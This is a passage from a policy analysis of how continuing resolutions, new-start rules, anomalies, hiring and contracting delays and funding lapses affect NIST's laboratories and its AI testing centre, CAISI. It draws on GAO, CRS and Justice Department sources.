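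A full-year CR could prevent the 2027 cut. If Congress kept STRS flat and removed earmarks, as it did in 2025, the laboratories would receive about $844 million, $118 million more than under the House bill. CAISI would probably miss out on the higher ceiling of $15 million, but it might still be better off. A ceiling doesn't guarantee any money, and NIST could more easily find $10 million for the center in a stable account than $15 million in one that had just lost a seventh of its laboratory money.

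### Why managers may spend less than the rate

A manager who expects a cut has good reason to start saving before Congress decides. Spending at the House level from 1 October would mean a 14% reduction spread evenly over the year. Waiting until March could mean a 26% reduction over six months, when many of the year's commitments would already have been made.

Some commitments are also hard to undo. If an agency's final appropriation is smaller than what it has already obligated, OMB advises it to return purchases for a refund, cancel orders that have not arrived and cancel grants. But NIST cannot recover salaries for work its staff have already done. If an agency has tried everything and is still over its total, the excess can be charged to the CR. This protects an agency that followed the rules in good faith, but few managers would want to rely on it.

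OMB can also approve less than the automatic share if it thinks the full share would undercut Congress's final decision. Because OMB is part of the administration that requested the lower budget, an agency's leaders may be reluctant to spend at the higher rate even when the law allows it.

But caution delays work needlessly if the cut never comes. A NIST manager who had planned fiscal 2026 around the President's request would have learned in late January, with just over eight months left in the year, that the laboratories had $87 million more than expected. Work put off in the autumn would then have competed for staff time with work already planned for the spring.

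A slowdown during a CR is weak evidence that the CR's rate was too low. The rate may have been high enough to continue all existing work, and managers may have spent less because they expected a smaller budget later. CAISI is especially exposed to this kind of saving because it has no guaranteed minimum funding.

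## New starts: which work a continuing resolution forbids

Besides limiting how much NIST can spend, a CR normally forbids new starts, which are projects or activities that had no funding authority in the previous year. At NIST, this rules out a separate programme that the agency had no power or money to run the year before, but it mostly allows new work inside an existing programme, including most new tests of AI models. Such work is mostly allowed because NIST pays for its laboratories from one large account that Congress barely subdivides.

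### What the clause covers

The standard clause bars the use of a CR's money for "any project or activity for which appropriations, funds ..." in the previous fiscal year. The 1992 edition of GAO's *Appropriations Law—Vol. II*, a legal manual on the use of federal money, quotes this wording from the CR for fiscal 1990. Congress still used it in November 2025.

The ban covers resuming work as well as starting it. If a programme lost its funding and authority in fiscal 2025 and did not get them back in 2026, NIST could not revive it under a fiscal 2027 CR, even with the same staff and equipment.

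The phrase "appropriations, funds, or other authority" can cover more than last year's spending act. "Funds" can include money left over from earlier years. "Other authority" can include contract authority, which Congress sometimes gives agencies so they can sign contracts before it appropriates the money.

The most important words are "not available", because they make the test depend on what an agency could have done the previous year. Older CRs barred any activity that the agency had not carried out that year. That wording led to conflicting interpretations, and Congress changed it. GAO reads the newer version to mean that a programme is not new if the agency had the authority and enough money to run it in the previous year, whether or not it did so.

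The ban on new starts applies only to money that the CR provides. NIST's leftover STRS money comes from earlier laws, so the agency could use it to start something new during a CR if those laws allowed the purpose.

Congress has to write the ban on new starts into each CR, and has sometimes left it out. The CR for fiscal 1981 funded the Department of Education according to a House-passed bill that included $25 million for loans to colleges. The loan programme had received no money since 1978, but GAO found that the department could make the loans because that CR had no general ban on new starts.

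### Drawing the line inside one large account

The phrase "project or activity" has two meanings in a CR. Where a CR provides money and sets the rate for operations, GAO takes the phrase to mean the whole appropriation, not the separate items in a budget request or committee report. NIST therefore complies as long as its STRS appropriation as a whole stays within the rate, so it can give one activity more than last year by giving others less.

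In the ban on new starts, the same phrase means an individual programme. GAO sets no minimum size for a programme, and the 2026 spending act does little to clarify what counts as one, because it does not divide the STRS money that is not earmarked into model testing, chip security or any other category.

NIST's lawyers therefore have to decide how broadly to describe the work that NIST could have done last year. If they describe CAISI's programme as "testing advanced AI models", a new kind of test is part of that programme and not a new start. But nearly every change is a new start if they treat each of last year's tests as a separate programme.

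Two old decisions support the broader description. In 1973, GAO decided that an agency's building project was not new, even though it had not been under way the previous year, because the agency had been able to spend money on construction in general, including plans and specifications.

The other decision, by the head of GAO (Comptroller General of the United States, 1972), is closer to AI testing because it concerned evaluations. For seven years, a national advisory council had been responsible for evaluating certain adult education programmes, at a cost of about $100,000 a year. In June 1972, Congress ordered it to evaluate specific programmes and deliver two reports, at an expected cost of about $223,000 a year.

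The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which paid the council's costs, thought this was a new activity. It pointed out that the council would have to judge specific programmes and report to congressional committees, and that the task would end with the second report. The council replied that it could already evaluate the same programmes if it chose to.

The Comptroller General agreed with the council that the ban did not apply, because the new law had mainly made optional evaluations compulsory, but called the question "not entirely free" from doubt. The 1972 CR still had the older wording, which barred activities "not being conducted" the year before, so an agency with the same facts would have a stronger case today.

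### The stricter rule for the Defense Department

The Defense Department has less freedom. According to the Congressional Research Service, the November 2025 CR barred it from producing items never before funded for production and from raising production rates above those sustained with fiscal 2025 funds. It also restricted some multiyear purchases.

The general clause that applies to NIST has no equivalent to the limit on production rates, so CAISI can do more of the same work if NIST finds the money. A similar limit on AI testing would stop CAISI from running more tests each month than last year's money had supported.

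Before fiscal 2018, the Defense Department identified about 75 weapons programmes that the ban on new starts would delay, and nearly 40 that the limit on production would affect. The Congressional Research Service, which reports these figures in an overview of CRs at the department, also describes a problem with projects funded from several accounts. For fiscal 2020, the Air Force wanted about $200 million less than the year before to develop a rescue helicopter and about $224 million more to buy it. A CR at the old rates would have left too much money in the research account and too little in the procurement account, and the Air Force could not have moved the surplus without help from Congress.

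CAISI is less exposed to this problem. It can use STRS funds to design a test, run it and publish the results, so the work does not have to change accounts as it matures. The defense figures are therefore a poor guide to how many NIST projects a CR would stop.

### Notice rules and caution

A new project at NIST can also stall because the agency has to notify Congress before moving money, or because managers prefer to wait. Staff may blame the CR in either case, but the remedies differ. Only Congress can lift the legal ban on using a CR's money for a new start. NIST can satisfy a notice rule by sending a letter and waiting, and if managers are being cautious, the agency's leaders can decide to go ahead.

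The 30-day notice rule in the House Appropriations Committee's 2027 report applies to new programmes and to increases above $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less. It also applies when an agency reorganizes or renames an office, contracts out work that federal employees now do, or adds money or staff to an activity for which Congress has "denied or restricted" funds. The notice letter must describe any effects on later budgets.

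The 2026 act's version of these rules applies during the current CR, and its thresholds may differ from those in the 2027 bill. With a 30-day wait, a letter sent on 1 October would leave 42 of the CR's 72 days for the work.

The notice rules can apply to work that the ban on new starts permits. Expanding existing testing is not a new start, but it could easily exceed $500,000. The committee also applies the rules to money left over from earlier years, so NIST could not use that money to avoid them.

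When a manager postpones a new test suite under a continuing resolution, it is hard to tell whether the law or caution caused the delay. The manager can cite the resolution's instruction to take only the most limited funding action, even though that instruction does not forbid the suite.

Many Defense Department managers plan for delay before a CR begins by scheduling few contracts for the first quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department's school for procurement staff teaches them to treat late appropriations as normal. If NIST managers plan the same way, a project may start in February because they scheduled it for then the previous summer, rather than because the CR blocked an earlier start.

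### Four cases at NIST

The table shows how the standard clause and the House committee's notice rules apply to four kinds of work, assuming that NIST pays with the CR's money and Congress has made no exception.

| Proposed work | Banned as a new start? | Notice to Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| A biological-risk test suite inside CAISI | Probably not | Only if it is large or counts as a new programme |
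| Twice as much of CAISI's existing testing | No | Almost certainly |
| Grants for locating AI chips | Probably | Yes |
| A new legal duty to test models, without money | Depends on NIST's earlier powers | Probably, if it needs much money |

Suppose CAISI wants to build a biological-risk test suite, with new questions and exercises, to measure whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Testing advanced models was already CAISI's job in fiscal 2026, and Congress had provided money that NIST could spend on it. NIST could have built the suite that year, so the modern clause should not stop it from doing so now. The 1972 decision supports this reading, since the council's evaluations of specific programmes also fell within a broader power to evaluate.

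The answer is less certain if the suite requires a different kind of work. Asking a model a set of questions is clearly testing. A two-year contract with a biology laboratory to check the model's advice through experiments looks more like a separate research project. NIST would need to show that it could have paid for such research in 2026. Cost matters mainly for the notice rules. In a $10 million programme, a $400,000 suite would fall below the threshold at which an increase requires notice.

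**Doubling existing testing** is the easiest case, because CAISI would not be starting or resuming anything. GAO allows an agency to fund one activity within an appropriation at a higher rate than last year, unless the CR itself forbids it. In the 1972 case, the council's work did not count as a new activity even though its costs were going to more than double.

The remaining obstacles are funding limits and notice requirements. If CAISI spent $5 million on testing last year, doubling that would add $5 million, 20 times the 5% threshold of $250,000. If the increase took the center above its $10 million ceiling for 2026, the appropriations committees could say that NIST was adding money to an activity whose funds they had restricted. NIST would also have to explain why doubling a program was the most limited action available.

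**Grants for locating AI chips.** The House Appropriations Committee wants NIST to fund these chip-security grants from CAISI's 2027 money. NIST would use the findings to write voluntary standards.

The committee's direction gives NIST no authority during the CR, because it accompanies a bill that the full House has not passed and the CR takes its terms from the 2026 act. The CR that applied to the college loans of 1981, by contrast, drew on a House bill and contained no ban on new starts.

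NIST would therefore have to show that it could have made these grants in 2026. It might argue that it already had general powers to pay for outside research and that STRS had enough money. But by that reasoning, hardly any grant programme would count as new at an agency with general grant-making powers. Chip security is also a different subject from model testing, and the grants would have their own purpose, applicants and results. A careful lawyer would probably tell NIST to wait for a regular appropriation or an exception.

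NIST could still prepare during the CR. GAO found, in a decision about a similar ban on starting new programmes, that an agency could plan for them because planning is an essential part of the budget process. NIST staff could probably consult chip companies and draft the rules for applicants, then open the competition once the money arrived. A CR of a few months might then delay the first grants by much less than its full length.

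Congress might give NIST a new legal duty to test certain models without appropriating money for the work. If the pending CAISI authorization bill became law during a CR, it could raise the question of whether NIST may start such testing before the CR ends.

Whether the ban applies depends on what the law changes. If the law requires tests that CAISI could already carry out voluntarily, the situation closely resembles the 1972 case, and NIST could pay for them from STRS. If it gives NIST a new power, such as forcing companies to hand over unreleased models, the ban probably applies because NIST had no authority for that work last year. If the law does both, NIST might be able to start the voluntary tests but not the compulsory ones.

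Even when the ban does not apply, CAISI gets no new money for a new duty, so it would have to delay other tests or persuade NIST to take money from another laboratory programme. An official who says that the CR prevents the new tests might mean that CAISI cannot afford them, which could still be true under a regular appropriation.

Congress can avoid these doubts by specifically funding the new activity in the CR. In the CR for fiscal 1985, it provided $400,000 to carry out a bill establishing a commission on the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33, although only the Senate had passed the bill. GAO concluded that the CR both authorized and funded the commission, since the provision would otherwise have been meaningless.

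### Anomalies: exceptions for named programmes

An anomaly is an exception in a CR that gives a named programme more money or freedom than the general rule allows. Agencies usually start by telling OMB which programmes a CR would harm. OMB decides which of these problems to raise, and the President normally sends Congress a list of requests before an expected CR. Congress can accept, change or ignore these requests, and it can add exceptions the administration did not request.

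An agency's request can fail at OMB, before Congress sees it. For fiscal 2018, the Defense Department gave OMB a list of about 75 delayed new starts and nearly 40 production problems. The Congressional Research Service found that the first CR addressed none of them. Congress extended that CR four times, and the fourth extension included an exception for some Air Force construction. It is unclear from this outcome how many of the requests OMB had passed on to Congress.

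Congress also has a reason to refuse anomalies, because a CR is supposed to be uncomfortable enough that both parties still want a final budget. Mark Cancian, a defense budget analyst quoted by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), warned that a CR with too many anomalies "starts looking like an appropriations bill". In an earlier review, the CRS described anomalies as rare relative to the number of programmes a CR covers.

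Small programmes sometimes get extra money under a continuing resolution (CR). The November 2025 CR let a Treasury office that works on terrorism and financial intelligence operate at a yearly rate of $237.7 million instead of $226.9 million. That $10.8 million increase is slightly more than CAISI's entire ceiling for 2026. The same CR gave the US Marshals Service an extra $30 million for protective work.

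NIST and CAISI received no anomaly in that CR. The Congressional Research Service lists six provisions for agencies in the CJS bill, and they concern the US Trade Representative, the Marshals Service, the Parole Commission, old Space Shuttle contracts, penalties for human trafficking and bankruptcy fees. The full-year CR of March 2025 gave NIST no increase either. These are two of the five CRs that have funded NIST since October 2024, and one of the others may contain an exception for NIST.

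The White House has also sent Congress requests for the CR that would follow the one expiring on 11 December 2026. Trapnell mentions money for defense, the Golden Dome missile defense project, fighting wildfires and unspecified "other priorities". None of the named items concerns NIST, but the other priorities could include a few million dollars for CAISI.

The lack of a known anomaly (an exception written into a CR) is weak evidence that CRs are holding back CAISI's testing, because NIST doesn't need one to continue or expand existing tests, and probably doesn't need one to add a new test suite. The chip grants are more likely to need one. Congress could let NIST begin them by adding one sentence to the next CR, but without extra money, the grants and model testing would have to share CAISI's existing budget.

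## Hiring and contracting on temporary money

A CR lets CAISI hire another tester for work it already does, as long as NIST has the money. Managers under CRs often leave such jobs vacant anyway, buy less, and sign contracts for weeks instead of a year. The best hiring figures, from the Defense Department, show recruitment about a fifth slower under CRs, although some of that gap is seasonal. NIST has lost more staff since 2025 than such a slowdown could explain, and its officials attribute the losses to resignations and similar programmes.

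### Why a manager leaves a job vacant

A salary continues after the CR that first funded it expires. Suppose CAISI hires a specialist on 1 December 2026 at $250,000 a year in pay and benefits. The job will have cost about $7,500 when the current CR ends on 11 December and about $208,000 by the end of September 2027, and it will cost another $250,000 the year after. CAISI can easily afford the first amount, but the manager has to guess whether Congress will fund the rest.

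A manager who waits to hire loses a few months of work, but one who hires and then receives a smaller budget has to find the money elsewhere, because ending a permanent federal job for lack of funds requires a formal layoff procedure. Waiting can look safer when the House is proposing to cut NIST's laboratory funding by 14%.

In 2009 GAO interviewed budget, programme and procurement officials at six agencies about CRs. The six were the FBI, the Bureau of Prisons, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Administration for Children and Families, and the health and benefits arms of the Department of Veterans Affairs. All six had left some jobs unfilled during CRs because officials did not know how many positions the final budget would support, or because they needed the money for something more urgent.

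The FBI also had to absorb rising costs, including higher pay and benefits and the full-year cost of people hired late in the previous fiscal year. An employee who started in July cost three months' pay in that fiscal year but twelve months' pay in the next. The FBI kept existing jobs vacant to cover these increases, which it would have faced even if its managers had known their final budget.

FDA officials worried that effort spent on hiring could be wasted. Federal managers choose from a list of qualified applicants that eventually expires. If the budget arrives too late or is too small, the agency may have to repeat the search.

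A long CR also shortens the time left to recruit. Under the House leaders' proposed extension to 19 March 2027, NIST would have 195 days of the fiscal year left. If advertising, interviews and security checks took four months, a job advertised on 20 March would be filled in late July, about ten weeks before the fiscal year ended. Officials told GAO that after a long CR they sometimes spent money on lower-priority items because these were quick to buy. If NIST instead saved the money for the following year, it would still lose the months of work.

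Late hiring does not always mean fewer staff by the end of the year. The Veterans Benefits Administration met its hiring goals in each of the four years before GAO's report, despite CRs. But its new claims processors needed up to 24 months of training, so hiring them late could reduce the agency's output a year or two later. CAISI might face a similar lag if new testers need time to learn its methods.

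Some managers risk hiring before Congress sets their full-year budget. During the 2009 CR, the FBI hired according to the President's budget request. This prevented a backlog, but officials said a smaller appropriation would probably have forced them to stop hiring for the rest of the year. The same strategy would not help NIST's laboratories in fiscal 2027, because the President has requested a cut.

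### How much hiring slows

GAO's 2009 findings on hiring come from officials' accounts. None of the six agencies tracked the cost of CRs, and they mostly could not name specific work they had lost because of late hiring. A panel of finance officials from 11 of the 15 cabinet departments described similar effects, which extends the account beyond the six agencies but does not measure the effects. *Budget Issues* (Sager 2013), a GAO statement to a Senate committee, repeats the 2009 findings, so it does not count as a second study.

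The 2022 GAO review, also based on interviews, covers three programmes: rent subsidies in rural areas, grants to predominantly Black colleges and help with household energy bills. Officials at the Agriculture Department, which runs the rent programme, said a CR could slow or pause hiring and that they might hold back job offers. Even so, officials at all three agencies said services had continued without major disruption. They were used to CRs and knew which activities to protect. These programmes mainly distribute money, so they are a limited guide to a laboratory whose output depends on its specialists.

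GAO's *Defense Budget* (2021) uses personnel records, which makes it better evidence on hiring. In fiscal 2017, 2018 and 2020, the Defense Department hired about 200 civilians a day under CRs and about 250 a day during the rest of the year. The table combines GAO's figures for the Army, Navy, Air Force and other defense organizations.

| Fiscal year | Days under CRs | Share of the year | Share of the year's hires |
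|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 216 | 59% | 53% |
| 2018 | 171 | 47% | 40% |
| 2020 | 80 | 22% | 20% |

If the department had hired at a steady pace all year, it would have taken on about 4,100 more people during the CRs in 2017 (6% of that year's hires), 6,400 more in 2018 (7%) and 1,900 more in 2020 (2%).

Even these modest figures may overstate the effect, because hiring also rises and falls with the seasons. The department had no CR in fiscal 2019, yet its hiring dipped at similar points in the year. CRs also overlapped with other events, such as the government-wide hiring freeze from January to April 2017, which fell entirely within that year's CR period.

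In 2019, which had no CR, the department hired 285 civilians a day, more than in the CR-free parts of the other years. CRs may reduce hiring even after they end, or the department may have had more jobs to fill in 2019. One year without a CR is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Hiring also varied widely among organizations under the same CR. In fiscal 2017, Army organizations did between 16% and 82% of their annual hiring during the CR period, and Air Force organizations did between zero and 100%. Some of the extremes may come from offices that hired only a few people, but the spread suggests that local needs and managers' choices matter a great deal.

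### Short contracts and the September rush

Agencies often match the length of a contract to the length of the CR. In late 2007, one federal prison signed three contracts with the same optometrist, covering 1 October to 16 November, 19 November to 14 December, and 17 to 21 December. According to GAO, the Bureau of Prisons would have signed one full-year contract if it had received its regular appropriation on time.

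The extra work grows with the number of contracts and extensions. The FBI had to adjust more than 7,550 purchase orders each time Congress extended a CR. Its accounting, budget and procurement sections estimated that they spent more than 600 hours managing the 2009 CR, not counting contract changes. The Veterans Health Administration estimated that a one-month CR cost its medical facilities over $1 million in lost productivity. These are officials' rough estimates, which GAO checked for plausibility but did not verify.

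CAISI is much smaller, so it probably has far fewer contracts to renew. Its greater risk is a gap in one important service. If it rented computing power only until 11 December, a late extension could interrupt a test, even though renewing one contract would take little paperwork.

Contract delays can also raise costs. The Bureau of Prisons attributed about $5.4 million in extra costs at one new prison to a delay in awarding the contract. In general, though, the six agencies could not document cost increases from a CR.

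Purchases that agencies postpone in autumn can pile up at the end of the fiscal year, when one-year money is about to expire. In September 2006, the Veterans Health Administration committed about $248 million of its $424 million annual budget for one-off maintenance projects. Long CRs contributed to this rush, but GAO notes that other factors did too.

A rush leaves less time to compare suppliers. The prison bureau's office for large purchases said competition suffered when a CR lasted more than three or four months. *Continuing Costs*, an academic study of federal contracting, hypothesizes that long CRs lead agencies to use more sole-source contracts, which they award without competition, and more cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government pays a supplier's expenses instead of a fixed price.

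Agencies can avoid some of these problems by changing when they sign contracts. Federal law allows a one-year contract for a recurring service to run from one fiscal year into the next. An agency can sign in July, pay with the current year's funds and have the service until the following June. The FDA and several military organizations have moved contracts to later in the year for this reason. If CAISI's computing contracts qualify as recurring services, CAISI could do the same and have its computing covered during most CRs.

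NIST can also carry its STRS money into the next fiscal year, so it has less reason to rush purchases in September. Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that the ability to carry over money reduced the temptation to buy whatever was quickest. However, a project that needs equipment in March gains little from being able to pay for it in October.

### What purchasing records show

In *Measuring the Effects of Federal Budget Dysfunction*, Brien, Letterle and Kantner (2022) tried to separate the effect of CRs from the normal spending cycle. They analyzed a random sample of Marine Corps purchase requests from fiscal 2016 to 2019, keeping 1,074 worth less than $250,000. The Marine Corps operated under CRs in the first three years but received its regular appropriation on time in 2019, which gave the researchers a comparison year.

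They compared the number of new requests each week, controlling for year and quarter. Staff filed about 2.2 to 2.3 fewer requests a week under CRs, a large reduction given that the four-year average was about five. The model does not show how many of the missing requests staff dropped and how many they filed later.

Seasonal patterns can easily look like the effect of a CR. Requests filed under a CR took about 24 days longer to be approved, but the researchers could no longer detect a CR effect on processing time once they controlled for the quarter. Requests for services were also smaller under CRs, averaging $39,281 instead of $57,544, but this difference lost statistical significance after the same adjustment.

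The fall in the number of requests is therefore the study's strongest result on whether CRs reduce buying, though it depends on a single comparison year at one military service. GAO's spending data are consistent with this result, since the military services generally committed money faster in the first quarter of fiscal 2019 than in the first quarters of years with CRs.

Slower buying does not necessarily delay a project. For its 2021 report, GAO searched 254 reports to Congress on major weapons programmes and found seven programmes whose reports specifically listed CRs as a possible cause of delays or higher costs. It then interviewed the officials in charge and found that CRs had not delayed any of the seven or raised their costs.

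This finding deserves considerable weight because GAO looked where harm seemed most likely. The Marine Corps, for example, wanted to order 56 amphibious vehicles in fiscal 2020, up from 30 the year before, but the CR barred it from increasing production. It ordered 30 during the CR and the other 26 afterwards, with no effect on schedule or cost.

The seven cases do not prove that CRs are harmless, because GAO relied on officials' accounts of the outcomes and says that its sample cannot represent all weapons programmes. Some programmes were also lucky. For example, the CR did not delay the Army's production decision on an armored vehicle because the decision was scheduled for a date after the regular appropriation arrived. But the late appropriation left less time to place orders and reduced the number of vehicles that could be built that year.

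Like STRS, the accounts that pay for weapons research and procurement stay open for more than one year, and military officials told GAO that this made programmes less sensitive to CRs. But a three-month delay would disrupt a vehicle programme that runs for many years less than it would disrupt a test of an AI model that its developer plans to release next month.

Totals for the whole government are less informative. Bloomberg Law's *Long-Term Stopgap Funding Reined in 40% of Federal Procurement* (2024) reports that agencies spent nearly a third of their yearly contract dollars during CRs over the previous decade, and 40% when CRs lasted more than 150 days. Steady spending would produce a similar share, since 150 days is 41% of a year. The figures don't measure how much contracting CRs prevent.

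The effect on agencies' final results is even harder to measure. The Congressional Research Service found little evidence either way on whether repeated long CRs had fundamentally weakened the armed forces.

### NIST's staff losses since 2025

Early in 2026, NIST officials told an advisory board how staff losses were affecting their work. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the agency had shed more than 700 positions since President Trump took office in January 2025. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which tests and validates encryption for the government, had lost about 89 employees in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left.

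NIST had no regular appropriation at any point that year, so all the losses coincided with a CR or the shutdown. That could make CRs look like the cause.

Kevin Stine, the laboratory's director, instead attributed NIST's staff losses to personnel initiatives such as resignations and voluntary deferments. The administration chose those policies and could have offered staff the same terms under a regular appropriation. Its decision to pursue layoffs during the 2025 shutdown was also separate from the lapse in funding.

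The size of the losses also suggests that CRs were not the main cause. The full-year CR held NIST's own laboratory funding flat. If the cost of each employee rose by 3%, the Information Technology Laboratory would have had to shed about 11 of its 378 staff to keep its payroll constant, but it lost 89.

CRs may still have made it harder to replace people, but President Trump also froze most federal civilian hiring on 20 January 2025. A manager who needed a replacement that spring faced both the freeze and an uncertain budget. The freeze would have blocked most hires even without a CR, so the CR could matter only for jobs that were exempt from the freeze, or after it ended.

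The encryption programme is an example of how staff losses can slow technical testing. Outside laboratories test a product, and NIST staff then review the results, which can involve hundreds of pages. The 30 most recent reviews took 348 days on average. NIST had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, partly by changing how it worked. David Hawes, the programme's manager, said this progress came "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would have been shorter if they had stayed.

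### Recruitment and turnover at CAISI

The losses across NIST do not show how many people CAISI has lost or still employs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes the center as "tiny" and says that staff have left. By then, the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

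If CAISI received its full $10 million budget and spent $7 million of it on staff at $250,000 each, it could employ about 28 people. Staff on loan or guest researchers could raise that number, and a smaller allocation from NIST would lower it.

*NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported on 3 March that CAISI was inviting AI experts to express interest in working there. NIST had received its regular appropriation on 23 January, so the timing fits the idea that agencies recruit once their budget is settled. But the invitation was also part of CAISI's work on the administration's AI plan, and we can't tell from the timing alone which reason mattered more.

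NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions federal hiring and guest researcher arrangements among the ways to work with the center. A guest researcher whose home institution pays the salary could join during a CR at little cost to NIST. For a permanent research scientist's job, NIST requires US citizenship and an application through the government's jobs website. The expression-of-interest form does not count as an application.

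CRs have had little to do with the turnover of CAISI directors. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days, according to the Associated Press. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described the appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in early November.

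All three leadership changes happened while NIST had a regular appropriation. The search for a permanent director was already under way in July, when funding was not in doubt, and continued into the current CR.

CAISI may lose more senior staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The plan emerged 12 days into the current CR, but the report links it to how the White House and the Commerce Department share control of the center, not to its funding. Losing three senior officials from a unit of perhaps 30 people could disrupt testing more than a short hiring delay would.

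### The cap on specially hired experts

The pending bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would make some hiring easier. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated three days before the committee approved the bill, would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 scientists and engineers without following the usual federal rules on appointment and pay. Their basic pay could be as high as the Vice President's.

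The limit appears to apply only to these special hires, since the bill separately lets the Secretary appoint other staff as needed. But the bill caps appointments "under this subsection", and the general power to appoint staff is in the same subsection, so the cap, read literally, might cover both groups.

At CAISI's present size, money could limit hiring about as soon as the cap would. If each expert cost $350,000 a year with benefits, 15 would cost $5.25 million, more than half of the center's 2026 funding ceiling. With the $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte proposed, they would cost about 5% of the budget, and the cap would become the tighter limit.

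Faster hiring would be especially useful after a long CR. If CAISI could recruit an expert in two months instead of four, an appropriation that arrived in March would pay for two more months of the expert's work before the fiscal year ended. But the bill provides no money, so CAISI would still have the same reason to wait. The bill would also require a yearly report on staffing gaps that includes ways to borrow specialists from other departments or organizations outside government.

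### How to isolate the effect of CRs

To measure how a CR affects hiring at NIST, researchers would need to compare it with a similar agency that followed the same hiring rules at the same time but already had full-year funding. The Agriculture Department's Agricultural Research Service, which also employs federal scientists, offers such a comparison for the winter of 2025–26. The department received full-year funding when the shutdown ended on 12 November, while NIST stayed on a CR until 22 January.

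Researchers could compare how many jobs each agency advertised, offered and filled per week during those 71 days, and again after NIST received its own appropriation. If the CR was slowing NIST's hiring, that hiring should have risen relative to the other agency's from late January. Researchers would need to allow for some delay, because OMB did not approve a full-year spending plan for STRS until 10 April, and to account for reorganizations and resignation programmes that affected one agency more than the other.

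This method wouldn't work on CAISI's hiring numbers alone, because CAISI hires so few people that one extra recruit could change the result. A record of each vacancy would be more useful, with the dates when managers requested, advertised and filled the job and the reason for each pause. If a manager had permission to hire and enough money for the year but stopped because the next budget was unknown, the CR would be a likely cause. If the job stayed empty through the summer of 2026, when NIST had its full appropriation, the CR could explain only the first part of the delay.

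## Lapses: which work the law lets continue

In a lapse, NIST has to stop most of the work that a CR would let it continue, even if its staff would wait for their pay. It may continue work with other funding (exempt work) and work that the law allows without current funding (excepted work), chiefly emergency work to protect life or property. Routine testing of AI models probably does not qualify as emergency work, although testing a dangerous model shortly before its release might. In its 2025 shutdown plan, the Commerce Department allowed CAISI to continue only work funded from outside annual appropriations and did not rely on the emergency exception.

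### Why staff cannot work now and collect their pay later

The Antideficiency Act is a group of laws, the oldest from 1870, that bar federal officials from committing money Congress has not provided. An official may not take on an obligation before Congress appropriates the money, unless another law permits it. The Congressional Research Service traces the Act to agencies that spent a year's money early and then asked for more. Congress had to pay or let the work stop, and it often paid. In 1905, for example, a congressman complained that the Navy had used up its annual appropriation in less than six months, partly by spending $500,000 of ship maintenance money on gun sights.

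An agency whose funding has lapsed cannot comply with the Antideficiency Act by delaying pay, because the government owes a salary as soon as an employee does the work. Suppose NIST's funding lapsed and a manager let a tester work on Monday 14 December 2026. The government would owe that day's pay even if it sent no money until January, and the Act forbids taking on that debt.

Staff cannot avoid the ban by working for free. Congress restricted voluntary services in 1884, after temporary workers at the Interior Department's Indian Office asked Congress to pay them for work the office had no money to fund. The Department of Commerce (2025) told staff in a furlough letter dated 30 October 2025 that they could not work as unpaid volunteers.

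The Justice Department allows free service when nobody could later claim payment for it. A guest researcher at CAISI whose university pays their salary might qualify. But under Commerce's 2023 shutdown plan, only employees and contractors who support continuing excepted work may use the department's buildings and computer systems once the department has finished shutting down.

Officials who break the Act can be suspended or dismissed, and a wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A manager who is unsure whether a test may continue therefore has a strong personal reason to stop it.

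### How the modern rule developed

Until 1980, agencies mostly stayed open during funding gaps. OMB told them to avoid hiring, new grants and non-emergency travel but did not tell them to send staff home. GAO did much the same when its own funding lapsed in October 1979. Congress usually approved the spending afterwards.

In March 1980, the Comptroller General concluded that officials broke the Antideficiency Act if they let employees work without an appropriation, but also that Congress did not want agencies to close. In the Department of Justice's *Applicability of the Antideficiency Act Upon a Lapse in an Agency’s Appropriation* (1980), Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti did not accept that both could be true. He reasoned that an agency either had legal authority to operate or did not, and that if it did, Congress would not need to approve the spending afterwards. He concluded that agencies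 without an appropriation could take on only the minimal obligations needed to close in an orderly way.

Civiletti allowed no exception for work that would cost more to stop than to continue, so NIST cannot keep a test running just because restarting it would be expensive. The Federal Trade Commission closed on 1 May 1980, apparently the first agency to close in a budget dispute.

A nearly government-wide lapse that October raised the question of what could stay open. In the Department of Justice's *Authority for the Continuance of Government Functions During a Temporary Lapse in Appropriations* (1981), Civiletti set a two-part test for emergency work:

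1. The work must have a "reasonable and articulable connection" to keeping people safe or protecting property.
2. There must be some reasonable likelihood that delaying the work would compromise that safety or protection "in some degree".

Congress feared that agencies would read this too broadly. In 1990 it amended the Act so that emergencies do not include "ongoing, regular functions of government" unless suspending them would imminently threaten life or property.

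Assistant Attorney General Walter Dellinger then tightened the second part of the test in the Department of Justice's *Government Operations in the Event of a Lapse in Appropriations* (1995), changing "in some degree" to "in some significant degree". In his example, briefly postponing routine maintenance on government vehicles might make them slightly less safe, but that is not an emergency. The threat must be close and require an immediate response.

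Dellinger also said that in a short lapse, agencies should assume private businesses will carry on as normal. Air traffic controllers therefore do emergency work, because aircraft will keep flying. He was less sure about a long lapse, which might leave time to arrange alternatives to the government's work.

### Exempt and excepted work

The Department of Commerce's *Plan for Orderly Shutdown Due to Lapse of Congressional Appropriations* (2023) lists five grounds for continuing work. The table shows how many employees the department expected to keep under each.

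| Ground | Type of work | Employees |
|---|---|---:|
| Money other than the current year's annual appropriation pays for the work | Exempt | 1,256 |
| A law expressly permits the work without an appropriation | Excepted | 0 |
| Another law necessarily implies that the work will continue | Excepted | 493 |
| The President needs the work to carry out constitutional duties | Excepted | 162 |
| Delay would probably compromise the safety of life or property in some significant degree | Excepted | 6,390 |

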